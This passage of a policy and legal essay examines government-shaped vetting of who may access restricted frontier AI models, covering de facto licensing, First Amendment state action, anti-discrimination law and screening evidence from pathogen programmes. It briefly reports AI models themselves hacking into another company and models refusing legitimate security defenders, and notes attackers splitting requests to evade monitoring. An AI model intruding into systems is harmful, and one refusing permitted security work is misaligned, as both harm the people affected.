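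In early November the text was still secret. By then the Commerce Department's testing centre, which had tested GPT-5.6, had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which again relied on anonymous sources, officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the department, so if the sources are right, its technical judgments about models now pass more directly to political staff.

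### Is it licensing?

Critics say the administration has built a licensing system while denying it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, described an informal regime with no consistent rules and no firm limits on state power. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, also calls it a de facto licensing system, and says outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. RUSI sees the question of access moving quietly out of open politics.

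Whether they are right depends on the episode. A licence is permission that someone needs before acting, from an authority that can refuse it and punish those who act without it. Anthropic needed one for eighteen days in June. Lutnick's first letter required a licence on pain of prosecution, and his second waived that requirement for the organisations he approved. This was licensing in law, not just in practice, although it came from an export statute rather than the June order.

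The GPT-5.6 preview is a closer case. OpenAI agreed to a request from officials, and there is no evidence that anyone threatened it. But two weeks earlier, the government had made Anthropic's best models unavailable in a single evening. The Center for American Progress says it is certain that OpenAI took note. It cites no document or witness, though the company's lawyers very likely noticed. OpenAI said it cooperated because that was the fastest way to a broad release, but a company that thought refusal would bring an export order would say the same thing. Whether such pressure turns a company's choice into the government's own act is a separate legal question.

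Since July there has been too little public evidence to tell whether companies need the government's approval for their partners, as CNBC's sources say, or can add a partner against its advice without penalty, as the White House's account implies. If CNBC's sources are right, the word "voluntary" means very little. A public example of a developer adding a partner against the government's advice would support the White House's account more than another denial would, but none of the reporting on these events mentions one.

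The administration's defence is that dangerous models were released before the rules were written. The June order allowed 60 days to write a framework, and Anthropic released its new models a week after the signing. Officials who believed that foreign military intelligence might get hold of Mythos 5 could hardly have waited until August to act. They also moved quickly to undo the restrictions. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, said that in two weeks the department had safeguarded security and kept America in the lead. Even Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though it objected that this should happen through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

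Later events gave the administration some support. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents of its own. Because the models themselves carried out the intrusions in these accounts, the incidents are a stronger reason to test models carefully before release than for officials to review customer lists.

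Restricting American models to vetted customers also protects less if attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere, but it delays defenders just as much. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, formerly the White House AI czar, warned that "this is how you lose the AI race".

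Urgency is a good reason to act first and explain afterwards. In June the government could have shut off access on Friday evening and sent Anthropic its evidence on Monday, with no loss of security. The argument gets weaker with time, since it covers the weeks before the framework, which is dated 31 July. The administration may have sound reasons to keep its technical threshold classified, since an adversary could learn from it which abilities worry American officials most. Those reasons don't obviously justify keeping secret what a hospital or a bank must show to become a trusted partner.

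## When constitutional limits apply to a company's refusal

The First Amendment bars the government from restricting freedom of speech, and the Fifth bars the federal government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process. Neither binds a private company. An applicant refused by OpenAI or Anthropic has a constitutional claim only if she can connect the refusal to the government.

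A refused applicant can try to prove state action, which means that the company's conduct counts as the government's own, so constitutional limits apply to the refusal itself. Or she can try to prove that an official coerced the company in order to punish her speech, in which case the official broke the law whether or not the company counts as part of the government. The advocacy group whose campaign the vetter considered harmful could use either argument. The penetration tester with the mistaken fraud record was not refused for anything she had said, so she would have to prove state action.

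### The company decides alone

Suppose a developer's reviewers reject the group's application because they dislike its campaign, and no government official has heard of the application. The Constitution is unlikely to help the group, for reasons the Supreme Court gave in two 1982 decisions.

In *Blum v. Yaretsky*, nursing-home patients in New York complained that they had no proper notice or hearing before their homes decided to move them to a lower level of care. The state licensed the homes, paid most patients' bills and adjusted the payments after a transfer. The Court still treated the transfers as private decisions, because doctors and administrators made them on medical grounds that the state didn't dictate. The government is normally responsible for a private choice only if it coerced the choice or encouraged it so strongly that the law must treat the choice as the government's.

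In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil*, by contrast, the Court found that a private supplier was a state actor because it had acted together with officials. The supplier claimed that a truck-stop operator owed it money. It got a writ from a court clerk, and the sheriff used the writ to freeze the operator's property before any trial. The Court asked whether the loss came from a right or rule that the state had created, and whether the supplier could fairly be called a state actor.

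A developer acting alone could refuse every group on one side of an issue without violating the First Amendment. A group that is refused access might argue that deciding who may hold a dangerous capability is the government's work. But in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court limited that argument to powers that government has traditionally and exclusively exercised, such as running elections, and software companies have always chosen their own customers. The First Amendment doesn't directly bind social media companies either, as the Free Speech Center notes, and they may police what users post.

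### Officials suggest or press for names

Officials may tell the developer that they would rather not see the group on its list, and may even criticise the group harshly, but they may not threaten the developer to keep the group off it.

The line between government advice and coercion comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a distributor lists of publications it considered bad for young people. It mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions and said the local police had the lists too. A police officer then visited to check what the distributor had done. The commission had no power to punish anyone and said it was only giving advice, but the Court found that the distributor had not complied voluntarily.

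In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this rule to business relationships. Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had investigated insurance that the NRA offered its members, some of which did break state law. According to the NRA, she then told executives at Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation, even though Vullo had allegedly offered leniency and interfered with insurance contracts rather than speech. The rule should therefore also bar officials from having an AI tool withheld to punish an applicant's opinions, even though the tool, such as one that finds software flaws, may not be speech.

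Courts ask whether a reasonable person would understand an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, how the recipient took the message, and whether the message mentioned consequences, but no single factor is decisive.

Some of them point towards coercion in the case of GPT-5.6, since officials had just used export controls against a rival of OpenAI. But no threat to OpenAI is publicly known, and proving one wouldn't be enough for the advocacy group. Officials had a security reason to limit the release, so the group would also have to show that officials wanted it excluded because of its views.

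Mild pressure may be enough to keep an applicant out. Techdirt's *Unanimous SCOTUS To States* quotes the Court's observation in *Vullo* that intermediaries often care less about a speaker's message than the speaker does, and so are less willing to anger a regulator. A developer that could lose a whole product line to an export order gives up almost nothing by turning away one small customer.

The group would also have to prove that the pressure caused the company to refuse it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pressed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that none of them had standing to seek an injunction. A plaintiff had to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform suppressed her posts on it. The platforms also had their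 own reasons to suppress posts. Facebook, for example, had announced stricter COVID-19 rules before White House officials began contacting it.

The group would probably have to prove that an official objected to it, or to groups like it, before the developer refused, and that the developer would otherwise have said yes. Developers have many independent reasons to refuse people, and they could cite a factor as loose as OpenAI's "risk considerations" in almost any case. The *Murthy* plaintiffs failed even after a court let them collect extensive evidence from the government. The group would start with a one-line letter, which is much weaker evidence than the NRA had. By the NRA's account, the chairman of the insurance broker Lockton had phoned to say that his company was cutting ties for fear of losing its licence.

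Some justices would accept less evidence than the majority required in *Murthy*. Justice Alito, in a dissent two others joined, argued that one plaintiff had shown enough and that the White House campaign had "all the hallmarks of coercion", the National Constitution Center reports.

Proof of past pressure might still not win the group access. The Supreme Court noted that once officials stop pressing, platforms remain free to keep policies they adopted under pressure. The group has one advantage over the *Murthy* plaintiffs, because its exclusion is a continuing harm rather than a predicted restriction on future posts. But a court order barring further pressure would help only if the developer was then likely to reconsider.

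Money damages are even less likely. The NRA sued a state official under a statute that generally doesn't cover federal officials. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers for damages for retaliating against their speech. Even in the NRA's case, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, an appeals court gave Vullo qualified immunity in July 2025. Qualified immunity protects officials who did not violate clearly established law.

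The tester would have to rely on the part of *Blum* about encouragement. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railways to give workers certain drug and alcohol tests. The Court still treated the tests as government searches, because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing and made its preference plain. The tester could argue that officials who urge developers to screen users do something similar. She would probably have to show that they encouraged the decision to refuse her, or the use of the faulty database, and not just careful vetting in general. It remains unclear how much encouragement is enough. An appeals court in the *Murthy* litigation looked for "active, meaningful control" over the private decision, and the Supreme Court declined to say whether that was the right standard.

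### Officials must approve each name

If a developer wants to admit the group and an official removes its name, the government itself has refused the group, so the group no longer needs to show that anyone coerced the developer. It must prove that the developer needed the official's approval, that the official withheld it, and that the group's views were the reason. The tester doesn't have to prove the last point, but she must show a protected interest in life, liberty or property, which the Constitution requires before anyone is owed due process.

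Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of 26 June comes closest to this situation. Anthropic still needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations outside the letter's annex, so a firm left off the annex could point to a rule the government had imposed, as *Lugar* requires. The firm would also have had to show that Anthropic wanted to serve it, because otherwise it would still have had no access even if a court had struck down the letter.

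A refusal can also remain private when officials approve the final list. Under *Blum*, the government doesn't become responsible for a private decision merely by approving it or going along with it. If the developer rejects the group on its own and sends officials 20 other names, all of which they accept, the officials have made no decision about the group.

The difficult case arises when a developer learns which applicants officials dislike and stops submitting their names. An excluded group would then need evidence that officials had conveyed a standard to the developer, such as an email saying that activist organisations would not pass. With that email, the group could compare itself to the publishers in *Bantam Books*, where it was also a distributor that removed the books.

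Applicants for Anthropic's highest tier may have an easier argument. Anthropic and the government review new applicants together, and the supplier in *Lugar* was a state actor because it acted jointly with officials. If officials have a real say in each decision, a refused applicant could argue for state action without proving any threat. If officials only check names against a database and leave the decision to Anthropic, the case looks more like *Blum*.

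An informal process makes all of this harder to prove. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order on AI rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Under a normal licensing statute, an official would have to issue a decision that the applicant could challenge in court, whereas a phone call to a developer may leave nothing to challenge.

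### The developer's own speech rights

Developers also have constitutional rights, which they could invoke against a law governing whom they admit. Their best precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. But the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, and that a state may not override those choices to get what it considers a better balance of opinion.

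A list of approved users is more like the recruiting visits in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) than like a feed. Anthropic announced its first Glasswing partners, but few readers would take the list as an endorsement of the partners' opinions, and most of what users do with the model stays private. In *FAIR*, the Court upheld a law that cut federal funds to universities whose law schools shut out military recruiters, because a school doesn't speak by hosting recruiters.

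The developer's argument gets stronger if a law controls what the model writes as well as who may use it. A developer that trained its model to decline certain requests could object to a law that made the model draft a group's campaign leaflets. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with language models, but not a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Courts have not settled the point. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if courts accepted the objection about leaflets, a developer would struggle to defend refusing to let the group scan its own messaging software for bugs as an editorial choice.

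A developer could also use these rights to defend its customers' access. Mark and Scher classify government limits on access to a model as an administrative prior restraint, which is a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They expect courts to allow such limits if the procedure has enough safeguards. A developer that sued because the government barred it from serving a customer would have letters and call records that the customer lacks. But it might be reluctant to sue the officials who will review its next model.

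### Laws that bind private companies

Some statutes limit whom a company may turn away. The oldest, 42 U.S.C. 1981, dates from just after the Civil War and gives everyone in the United States the same right to make contracts as white citizens. In *Runyon v. McCrary* (1976), the Supreme Court applied it to private schools that excluded Black children, and rejected the argument that the schools had a right to choose their associates. A developer that refused an applicant because of race or ethnic ancestry would violate Section 1981. The applicant would have to show that she would have been accepted but for her race, a standard the Court confirmed in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020).

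Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether 42 U.S.C. § 1981 forbids private companies to discriminate against noncitizens. In *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce*, one court held that a bank could refuse a credit card to a lawful resident because he was not a citizen. In *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998), another held that the statute does forbid such discrimination, relying partly on a 1991 amendment. This matters for restricted models because export rules can require a developer to exclude foreign nationals. A developer that does only what a valid rule requires has a good defence, but one that turns away all noncitizens as a precaution is taking a legal risk in much of the country. Anthropic avoided the issue in June by switching off its models for everyone.

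California's Unruh Civil Rights Act goes further. It covers businesses of every kind and lists religion, national origin, citizenship and immigration status among the forbidden grounds for discrimination. It also applies to online services. In *White v. Square* (2019), a bankruptcy lawyer objected to a payment company's terms, which excluded bankruptcy lawyers. The California Supreme Court held that he could sue after visiting the website intending to sign up, even though he never signed up.

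The Unruh Act doesn't list political opinion as a protected characteristic. California courts once treated the list as a set of examples, but in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991) the California Supreme Court limited additions to personal characteristics similar to those listed. The advocacy group's claim under the act would therefore be doubtful, while a church that a developer refused because of its faith would have a clear claim.

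A few cities directly protect customers from political discrimination. Washington, D.C. forbids businesses open to the public to discriminate by political affiliation, which it defines as belonging to or endorsing a party. That would not protect a group that campaigns on an issue but backs no party. Seattle's ordinance covers political ideology more broadly. Such laws may not apply to a service that exists only online. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a conservative group's claim under the D.C. law against Google and other technology companies, because the city's courts had read the law as covering only physical places.

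### The order on politicised bank closures

Federal officials have already demanded political neutrality from one private industry, banking. President Trump's *Executive Order 14331* (2025) declares that no American should lose financial services because of protected beliefs, affiliations or political views. It tells regulators to act against "politicized or unlawful debanking", which covers closing or restricting a customer's account over political or religious beliefs, or over a lawful business that the bank dislikes for political reasons. Banks must base decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses".

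The order also called for a remedy that applicants refused access to an AI model don't have. It required the Small Business Administration, which guarantees loans, to tell its lenders to look for customers they had turned away in violation of the agency's rules, notify them and offer them service again. But the order gives customers no right they can enforce in court against the government.

In April 2026 two bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), published a final rule in the Federal Register (2026) to carry out part of the order. The rule bars the regulators from penalising a bank over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will make the bank unpopular for reasons unrelated to its finances. It also bars them from requiring, instructing or encouraging a bank to drop a customer because of political views or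 protected speech. The Federal Reserve proposed similar limits in February, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026).

The word "encourage" makes this rule stricter than the Constitution. In public letters, Vullo encouraged insurers and banks to manage the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA, and the lawsuit over those letters depended on whether she had made a threat. A federal examiner who wrote such a letter today would probably break the rule even if the letter contained no threat. If a similar rule covered officials who review AI partner lists, a refused applicant would not have to argue about whether an official had persuaded or coerced the company, but she would still have to find out that the two had talked.

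The rule doesn't restrict banks' own choices, so a banker who acts on a dislike of a customer's politics without prompting from a regulator doesn't violate it. Some commenters on the draft wanted to preserve that freedom and argued that fossil fuel and digital asset companies are not a protected class with a right to a bank account. Others said that a bad reputation can damage a bank, or that the regulators had not shown that their concern with reputation had caused account closures. The regulators replied that the potential for misuse was reason enough to stop considering reputation, and that their data showed that considering it did not help predict bank failures.

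The evidence that banks turned customers away over their industry is stronger than the evidence that they did so over opinions. In October 2026 the OCC reported that each of the nine biggest national banks it supervises had kept policies that "may have led" to refusals over beliefs or lawful business, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, went further and called this "irrefutable evidence" that banks had discriminated. The detailed examples mostly concern sectors such as coal and firearms. The OCC's earlier findings also covered private prisons, tobacco and pornography, according to American Banker's *OCC says banks limited ties to controversial sectors*, so the banks were not avoiding only one party's causes.

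The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025) noted that those earlier findings were also weak because the OCC had not examined how far it and other agencies had pushed banks to drop customers. The order itself blames regulators for such pressure. The demand for neutrality also depends on who is in office. The OCC issued a fair-access rule in the last weeks of Trump's first term, and the Biden administration soon put it on hold (Covington, 2025).

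Gould complained in *OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026) that bank staff sometimes created "procedural frictions that achieved the same result" as cutting a customer off. An AI developer could do the same to the advocacy group by asking for another document every month, and a rule that covered only formal refusals would not apply.

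## Which facts about an applicant predict misuse

The bank regulators dropped reputation risk partly because considering it had not helped them predict which banks would fail. An AI vetter can likewise test whether a fact about an applicant helps predict who would misuse a restricted model. OpenAI and Anthropic present their criteria without evidence that they predict misuse, so most of the evidence has to come from older efforts to keep spies out of government and to stop people who would misuse dangerous pathogens from getting them.

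### When misuse is rare

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a restricted model and 20 of them would misuse it. The vetter's screen catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags only 2% of the other applicants. It stops 18 people who would misuse the model but also refuses about 2,000 who wouldn't, so fewer than 1 in 100 of those refused would have misused it.

If the vetter cuts the rate of false flags to 0.2%, still catches the same 18 dangerous applicants and misses the same two, it refuses about 200 harmless people. Dangerous applicants then make up about 8% of refusals. That is far better, but the vetter still refuses about eleven harmless people for every dangerous one.

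The vetter might achieve the same improvement without a better screen by telling the people it flags what it found and letting them respond. If that cleared nine in ten of the harmless applicants and none of the dangerous ones, about 200 wrongful refusals would remain, as with the better screen. The penetration tester with the mistaken fraud record would be among the 1,800 people cleared. In practice, some dangerous applicants would probably persuade the vetter to clear them too.

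Real screens can do much worse than 2%. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) repeats a calculation about a polygraph test for 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. If the examiners set the test to catch eight spies, about 1,600 loyal employees also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 loyal employees fail, eight of the ten spies pass. The Council's committee, which was studying access to dangerous pathogens and toxins (called "select agents" in American law), concluded that screening for something so rare requires extremely accurate tests, and that none existed for this purpose.

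Whether 2,000 wrongful refusals are too many depends on what the 18 dangerous applicants stopped would have done. If one attack could shut down a country's hospitals, a vetter might reasonably accept about 110 wrongful refusals for each dangerous applicant it stops. It also depends on who is wrongly refused. A screen that flags people with few public records will keep refusing young, foreign and self-employed applicants, and the next developer will refuse them too if it uses the same database.

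### Identity, records and nationality

Verifying an applicant's identity reveals very little about her intentions, but it makes other checks possible, gives investigators someone to look for after an attack, and makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. A criminal can evade the check by using a stolen passport or paying someone with valid documents to apply. It also doesn't stop an attacker who applies under his own name. The National Research Council noted that the people accused or convicted in a number of major American espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening. Identity checks are hardest on people without standard documents and on security researchers who have good reasons to keep publishing under a pseudonym.

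Vetters look at criminal records to find people who have already shown that they will break the law. A recent conviction for breaking into computers is plainly relevant to a model that can do the same, while a twenty-year-old conviction for selling cannabis has little to do with it. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, looked for checks that could identify dangerous insiders in pathogen laboratories. Its report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, lists freedom from felony convictions among the reasonable things to ask of staff, but the board was unsure whether the traits on its list predicted who would become a threat. Criminal records miss everyone who has never been caught, contain errors like the tester's merged file, and partly reflect where the police choose to look.

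Sanctions lists name people and organisations that a government forbids others to do business with. A true match usually settles the matter legally, so the vetter doesn't have to predict misuse. But a sanctioned group can apply through a new company, and an honest applicant can share a name with someone on the list. False matches fall mostly on people with common names, especially names that have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Asking for a date of birth will clear up most of them.

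There is more evidence about foreign ties, but it is easy to misread. The National Research Council cites a 2008 analysis of about 170 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. Of those who began in or after 1990, 58% had relatives or close friends overseas, and 35% were naturalised citizens. But a vetter needs to know what share of people with foreign ties are spies, which these figures don't measure. Millions of Americans have relatives abroad and almost none of them are spies, so refusing them all would repeat the invented example on a larger scale. The post-1990 group was also so small that one person made up 7% of it on one measure. Everyone in the study was a US citizen, so a ban on foreigners would not have stopped any of them.

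Someone vetting applicants for access to an AI model may worry less about their loyalty than about a foreign government forcing them to hand over access, a risk Anthropic listed in October. That risk depends more on where an applicant lives and works than on nationality. A rule based on nationality would treat an engineer who fled a government twenty years ago the same as one who still works for it.

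### Employers, funders and customers

An employer knows what its staff do each day and may notice when something changes. It has usually done some vetting too. Fewer than 1% of the people whom laboratories put forward for access to select agents failed the federal check, and NSABB thought this was partly because the laboratories had already turned away unsuitable candidates.

A respected employer is little guarantee against misuse. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked for many years at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He never stood trial.

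Relying on employers is hardest on independent researchers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets individuals apply in the ordinary way for its penetration-testing tier, so a self-employed tester is worse off than a bank employee with half her experience. A vetter knows less about someone without an employer, but it could ask her for more evidence, such as client references, before refusing her for that reason.

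Funders and customers matter because they may end up with what the applicant produces. A testing firm that gets most of its income from one foreign ministry might pass the flaws it finds to that ministry, willingly or under pressure. The closest evidence is again the espionage study, in which half of the later spies had foreign business or professional connections. This figure has the same weakness as those on relatives. Customer lists can also be hard to rely on or obtain, because a front company can hide its real customer behind a respectable one and an honest firm may have promised its clients not to name them. For nonprofits such as the advocacy group, a list of donors is more likely to reveal political views than a security risk.

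An applicant's finances are an even weaker guide. Money was the only motive for 47% of the spies who began before 1980 and for 74% of those who began in the 1980s, but for only 7% of those who began later. An agency that used its past cases to design a screen around debt in 1989 would have been looking for the wrong thing in the 1990s. NSABB considered credit checks for pathogen researchers and called them "essentially meaningless", because the researchers ranged from graduate students to tenured professors, with finances that varied accordingly.

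### Skill, security and past behaviour

A professional record mostly shows whether an applicant can do the work. It can expose a false story, since someone who claims ten years as a security tester should be able to name a client or a published vulnerability. But attackers need the same skills, so a long list of discoveries doesn't prove an applicant is honest. Requiring a record also shuts out beginners, as well as experienced people whose best work is confidential. Integrity tests, which are questionnaires about honesty and attitudes to theft, predict ordinary misconduct at work. But the National Research Council repeated an earlier finding that no research had linked the results to the kinds of harm that matter in national security.

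Checking the security of an applicant's systems addresses a different risk, that an outsider will steal an honest user's access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, studied this risk for outside organisations that test AI models. They consulted 39 experts and identified seven kinds of risk, including stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. Their severity ratings are the experts' judgments and don't show how often such thefts happen. A vetter can state security requirements exactly, an applicant who fails can fix the problem and reapply, and a reviewer has little chance to bring in opinions about the applicant. Meeting them is expensive for small organisations, though, and a rural hospital with one IT technician may need the model's help finding security flaws more than a bank that passes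 easily.

Past conduct on a developer's own platform is the fact closest to what the vetter wants to predict. Someone who used a weaker model to write ransomware last year is a bad candidate for a stronger one. But a vetter may mistake blocked requests for attempts at misuse. When Campbell and colleagues tested older models on requests from legitimate defenders, the models refused more often if the user mentioned having authorisation. A vetter that scored applicants by how often models refused them would therefore have penalised people for doing security work and saying they were authorised. A reviewer can avoid this by reading the blocked requests, but that won't catch an attacker who opens a new account and behaves well until approval.

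Public statements might reveal a plan. If an applicant posts that he will break into the local water company, a vetter should take that seriously. Support for a cause is much weaker evidence, because almost no one who holds even an extreme opinion attacks anything. In 1981 work on terrorism quoted by the National Research Council, Crenshaw wrote that terrorists' "outstanding common characteristic" was "their normality". Careful attackers say nothing in public, so a search of public posts mainly burdens people who argue a lot, make jokes that translate badly, or criticise the vetter. Security researchers are especially likely to be misjudged, because someone outside the field can mistake a working exploit, published to embarrass a manufacturer that is slow to fix a flaw, for a threat. Whether the government may lawfully consider such statements is a separate question.

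### Watching approved users

A vetter that expects to catch some misuse later can refuse fewer people at the start. Suppose the vetter in the invented example uses a looser screen that stops 12 of the 20 dangerous applicants and refuses 100 harmless ones. If monitoring catches six of the eight dangerous people who get in before they do serious harm, two remain, the same number the strict screen let through. The vetter has also refused about 1,900 fewer harmless people than it would have with the strict screen.

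Monitoring can do this because it relies on better evidence. Before approval, a vetter has to guess from an applicant's background what she will do with the model, but afterwards the developer can see whether she scans her client's network or a stranger's. Monitoring also produces false alarms, and if it flagged 1% of the harmless users in a year, it would flag almost 1,000 people. But a false alarm can harm the user much less than a refusal, because the developer can ask her for the client's letter of authorisation and leave her access on while she looks for it.

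Monitoring users can replace only some of the screening of applicants. It only works if the harm is slow enough to interrupt, and nobody can recall an exploit once the model has written it. Attackers can get past both monitoring and the model's refusals by splitting an attack into requests that look harmless. Reading users' requests also exposes their clients' secrets to the developer. These limits matter most for the least restricted models, where one session could do great damage, so strict screening is easier to justify there than for a tier that mostly helps people analyse malware. Developers can also limit the damage without reading users' requests. Hurel and colleagues, for example, recommend giving evaluators only the access their task requires and ending it on a set date.

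The Ivins case shows what can happen when people with access are not reviewed again. The Army granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the anthrax letters, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009, according to CBS News. It removed his access to the anthrax strain used in the attacks only in November 2007, after the FBI had raided his house. A panel of experts that later reviewed his psychiatric records concluded that his "decades-long history of mental problems should have disqualified" him from getting a clearance or working with dangerous pathogens, Lawfare reported. Yet the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) reports that no member of the panel believed a bioterrorist profile exists. These positions are compatible because a reviewer can find alarming facts in one person's file without being able to describe the type of person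 who commits such crimes.

Colleagues may notice things that a database doesn't contain. Drawing on research into insider attacks, the National Research Council concluded that truly spontaneous attacks are rare, because most attackers show some sign between having the idea and acting on it. It therefore recommended training laboratory staff to recognise and report such signs. Part of that research consists of case studies of people who did attack, so it is less clear how many others showed the same signs and never attacked. The self-employed tester has no colleagues to notice such signs, which is a fair reason to monitor her use more closely but a weaker reason to refuse her access.

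Strict screening can also make an organisation careless later. The Council cites a warning from industrial psychologists that an employer who starts testing applicants for honesty may then remove the security cameras, which could increase theft.

### The closed list for dangerous pathogens

Americans who want to work with anthrax or the plague bacterium go through a vetting system that deliberately asks very little about character. The laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the laboratory first decides that a person has a legitimate need for access and then submits the person's name. A unit of the FBI called the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches criminal, immigration, national security and other databases. It doesn't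 interview the applicant's neighbours or decide whether she seems trustworthy. Its main task is to find out whether she is a "restricted person", which the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines in section 175b of title 18 as someone who:

- is under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- has a conviction for such a crime
- is a fugitive from justice
- unlawfully uses a controlled substance
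- is in the United States illegally
- has been "adjudicated as a mental defective" or committed to a mental institution
- is a national of a country that the State Department has found to support terrorism repeatedly (unless she is a US permanent resident), or acts for such a country's government
- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- belongs to a terrorist organisation or acts for one

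Officials must refuse anyone on this list. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* also lets them refuse anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent organisation, or of being a foreign agent. They may also refuse anyone when this is "necessary to protect public health and safety", a standard about as open-ended as OpenAI's "risk considerations".

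The government must promptly notify a refused applicant. She then has 180 days to appeal in writing and state the facts she relies on, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review*. An appeal can help someone whose record is wrong, but it offers little to someone who was convicted thirty years ago and has lived blamelessly since, because refusal is mandatory for her. The National Research Council recommended in 2009 that appeals also consider the circumstances of a disqualifying fact.

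By the time of the Council's study, programme officials had processed 31,349 applications and rejected 192, or about 0.6%. Of 58 appeals, 22 succeeded. Since appeals could only correct factual errors at the time, more than a third of those who appealed had been refused because of a mistake. The tester's merged record is therefore a realistic example, and the figures give a rough idea of how useful it can be to let applicants correct the facts.

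The Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals and people approved at more than one laboratory, and 8,902 people had access at the end of the year. It refused 18 people as restricted persons that year. Seven were in the country illegally, six had serious convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment and one fell under the mental health category. The programme refused no one for links to a terrorist organisation or a hostile government. Four of the 18 appealed and none won. The programme refused 17 people in 2023, and between 10 and 30 in every year from 2015.

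It is hard to tell from these figures how well the screen works. A low refusal rate could mean that it is too weak, or that laboratories and the prospect of an FBI check keep unsuitable people from applying. The National Research Council pointed out that nobody knew how many dangerous people had applied, so the rate couldn't show which explanation was right. The programme also reports no deaths among laboratory workers, and no illnesses among the public, from work in regulated laboratories since 2003, but that record mostly reflects how carefully people handle the pathogens rather than how well the screen works.

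A closed list is fast to check, and applicants can find out in advance whether they are on it. It also leaves an FBI analyst little room to act on a dislike of someone's opinions. The advocacy group's engineers would pass, however divisive its campaign, unless officials used one of the looser grounds. The tester would fail at first, but she could appeal and correct the record.

The list is also crude. It treats a tax fraud from 1995 like an armed robbery from last year, with no time limit on either. It covers commitment to a mental institution but not voluntary treatment, so someone with a history like the one the Ivins panel described could stay off it for years. The FBI checks for current drug use partly through a question on the application form, where applicants can lie. Most important, the list would not exclude someone who planned to steal anthrax but had a clean record.

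The government partly makes up for this with later checks. Approval lasts at most three years. By 2009 the FBI was automatically notified when an approved person was arrested, and it checked approved names against a terrorism watchlist and other databases about every six months. Laboratories must also report any missing material. In 2024 the programme reported nine losses to the FBI. The laboratory recovered the material in one case, and the other eight resulted from poor record-keeping. When theft is this rare, even good monitoring produces mostly false alarms, but investigating them did not require refusing any scientist.

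The government has moved some judgments of character to employers. A 2012 rule in the Federal Register, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002*, requires laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, to assess staff before giving them access and to monitor them afterwards. About half of all registered laboratories held Tier 1 agents in 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* describes a "whole person" assessment that can cover work history, references, minor offences and even arrests that never led to a conviction. In 2009, before the rule, NSABB had found little evidence that such additional assessments identify dangerous insiders.

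An employer knows its staff better than the FBI and can weigh an old mistake against ten good years. But each laboratory sets its own policy, and the program's figures on refusals include only the people the FBI identified. The guidance also suggests asking referees about "potential conflicting allegiances", which one supervisor might take to mean a second salary from a foreign military and another a colleague's politics.

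## Political views, past speech and association as grounds for refusal

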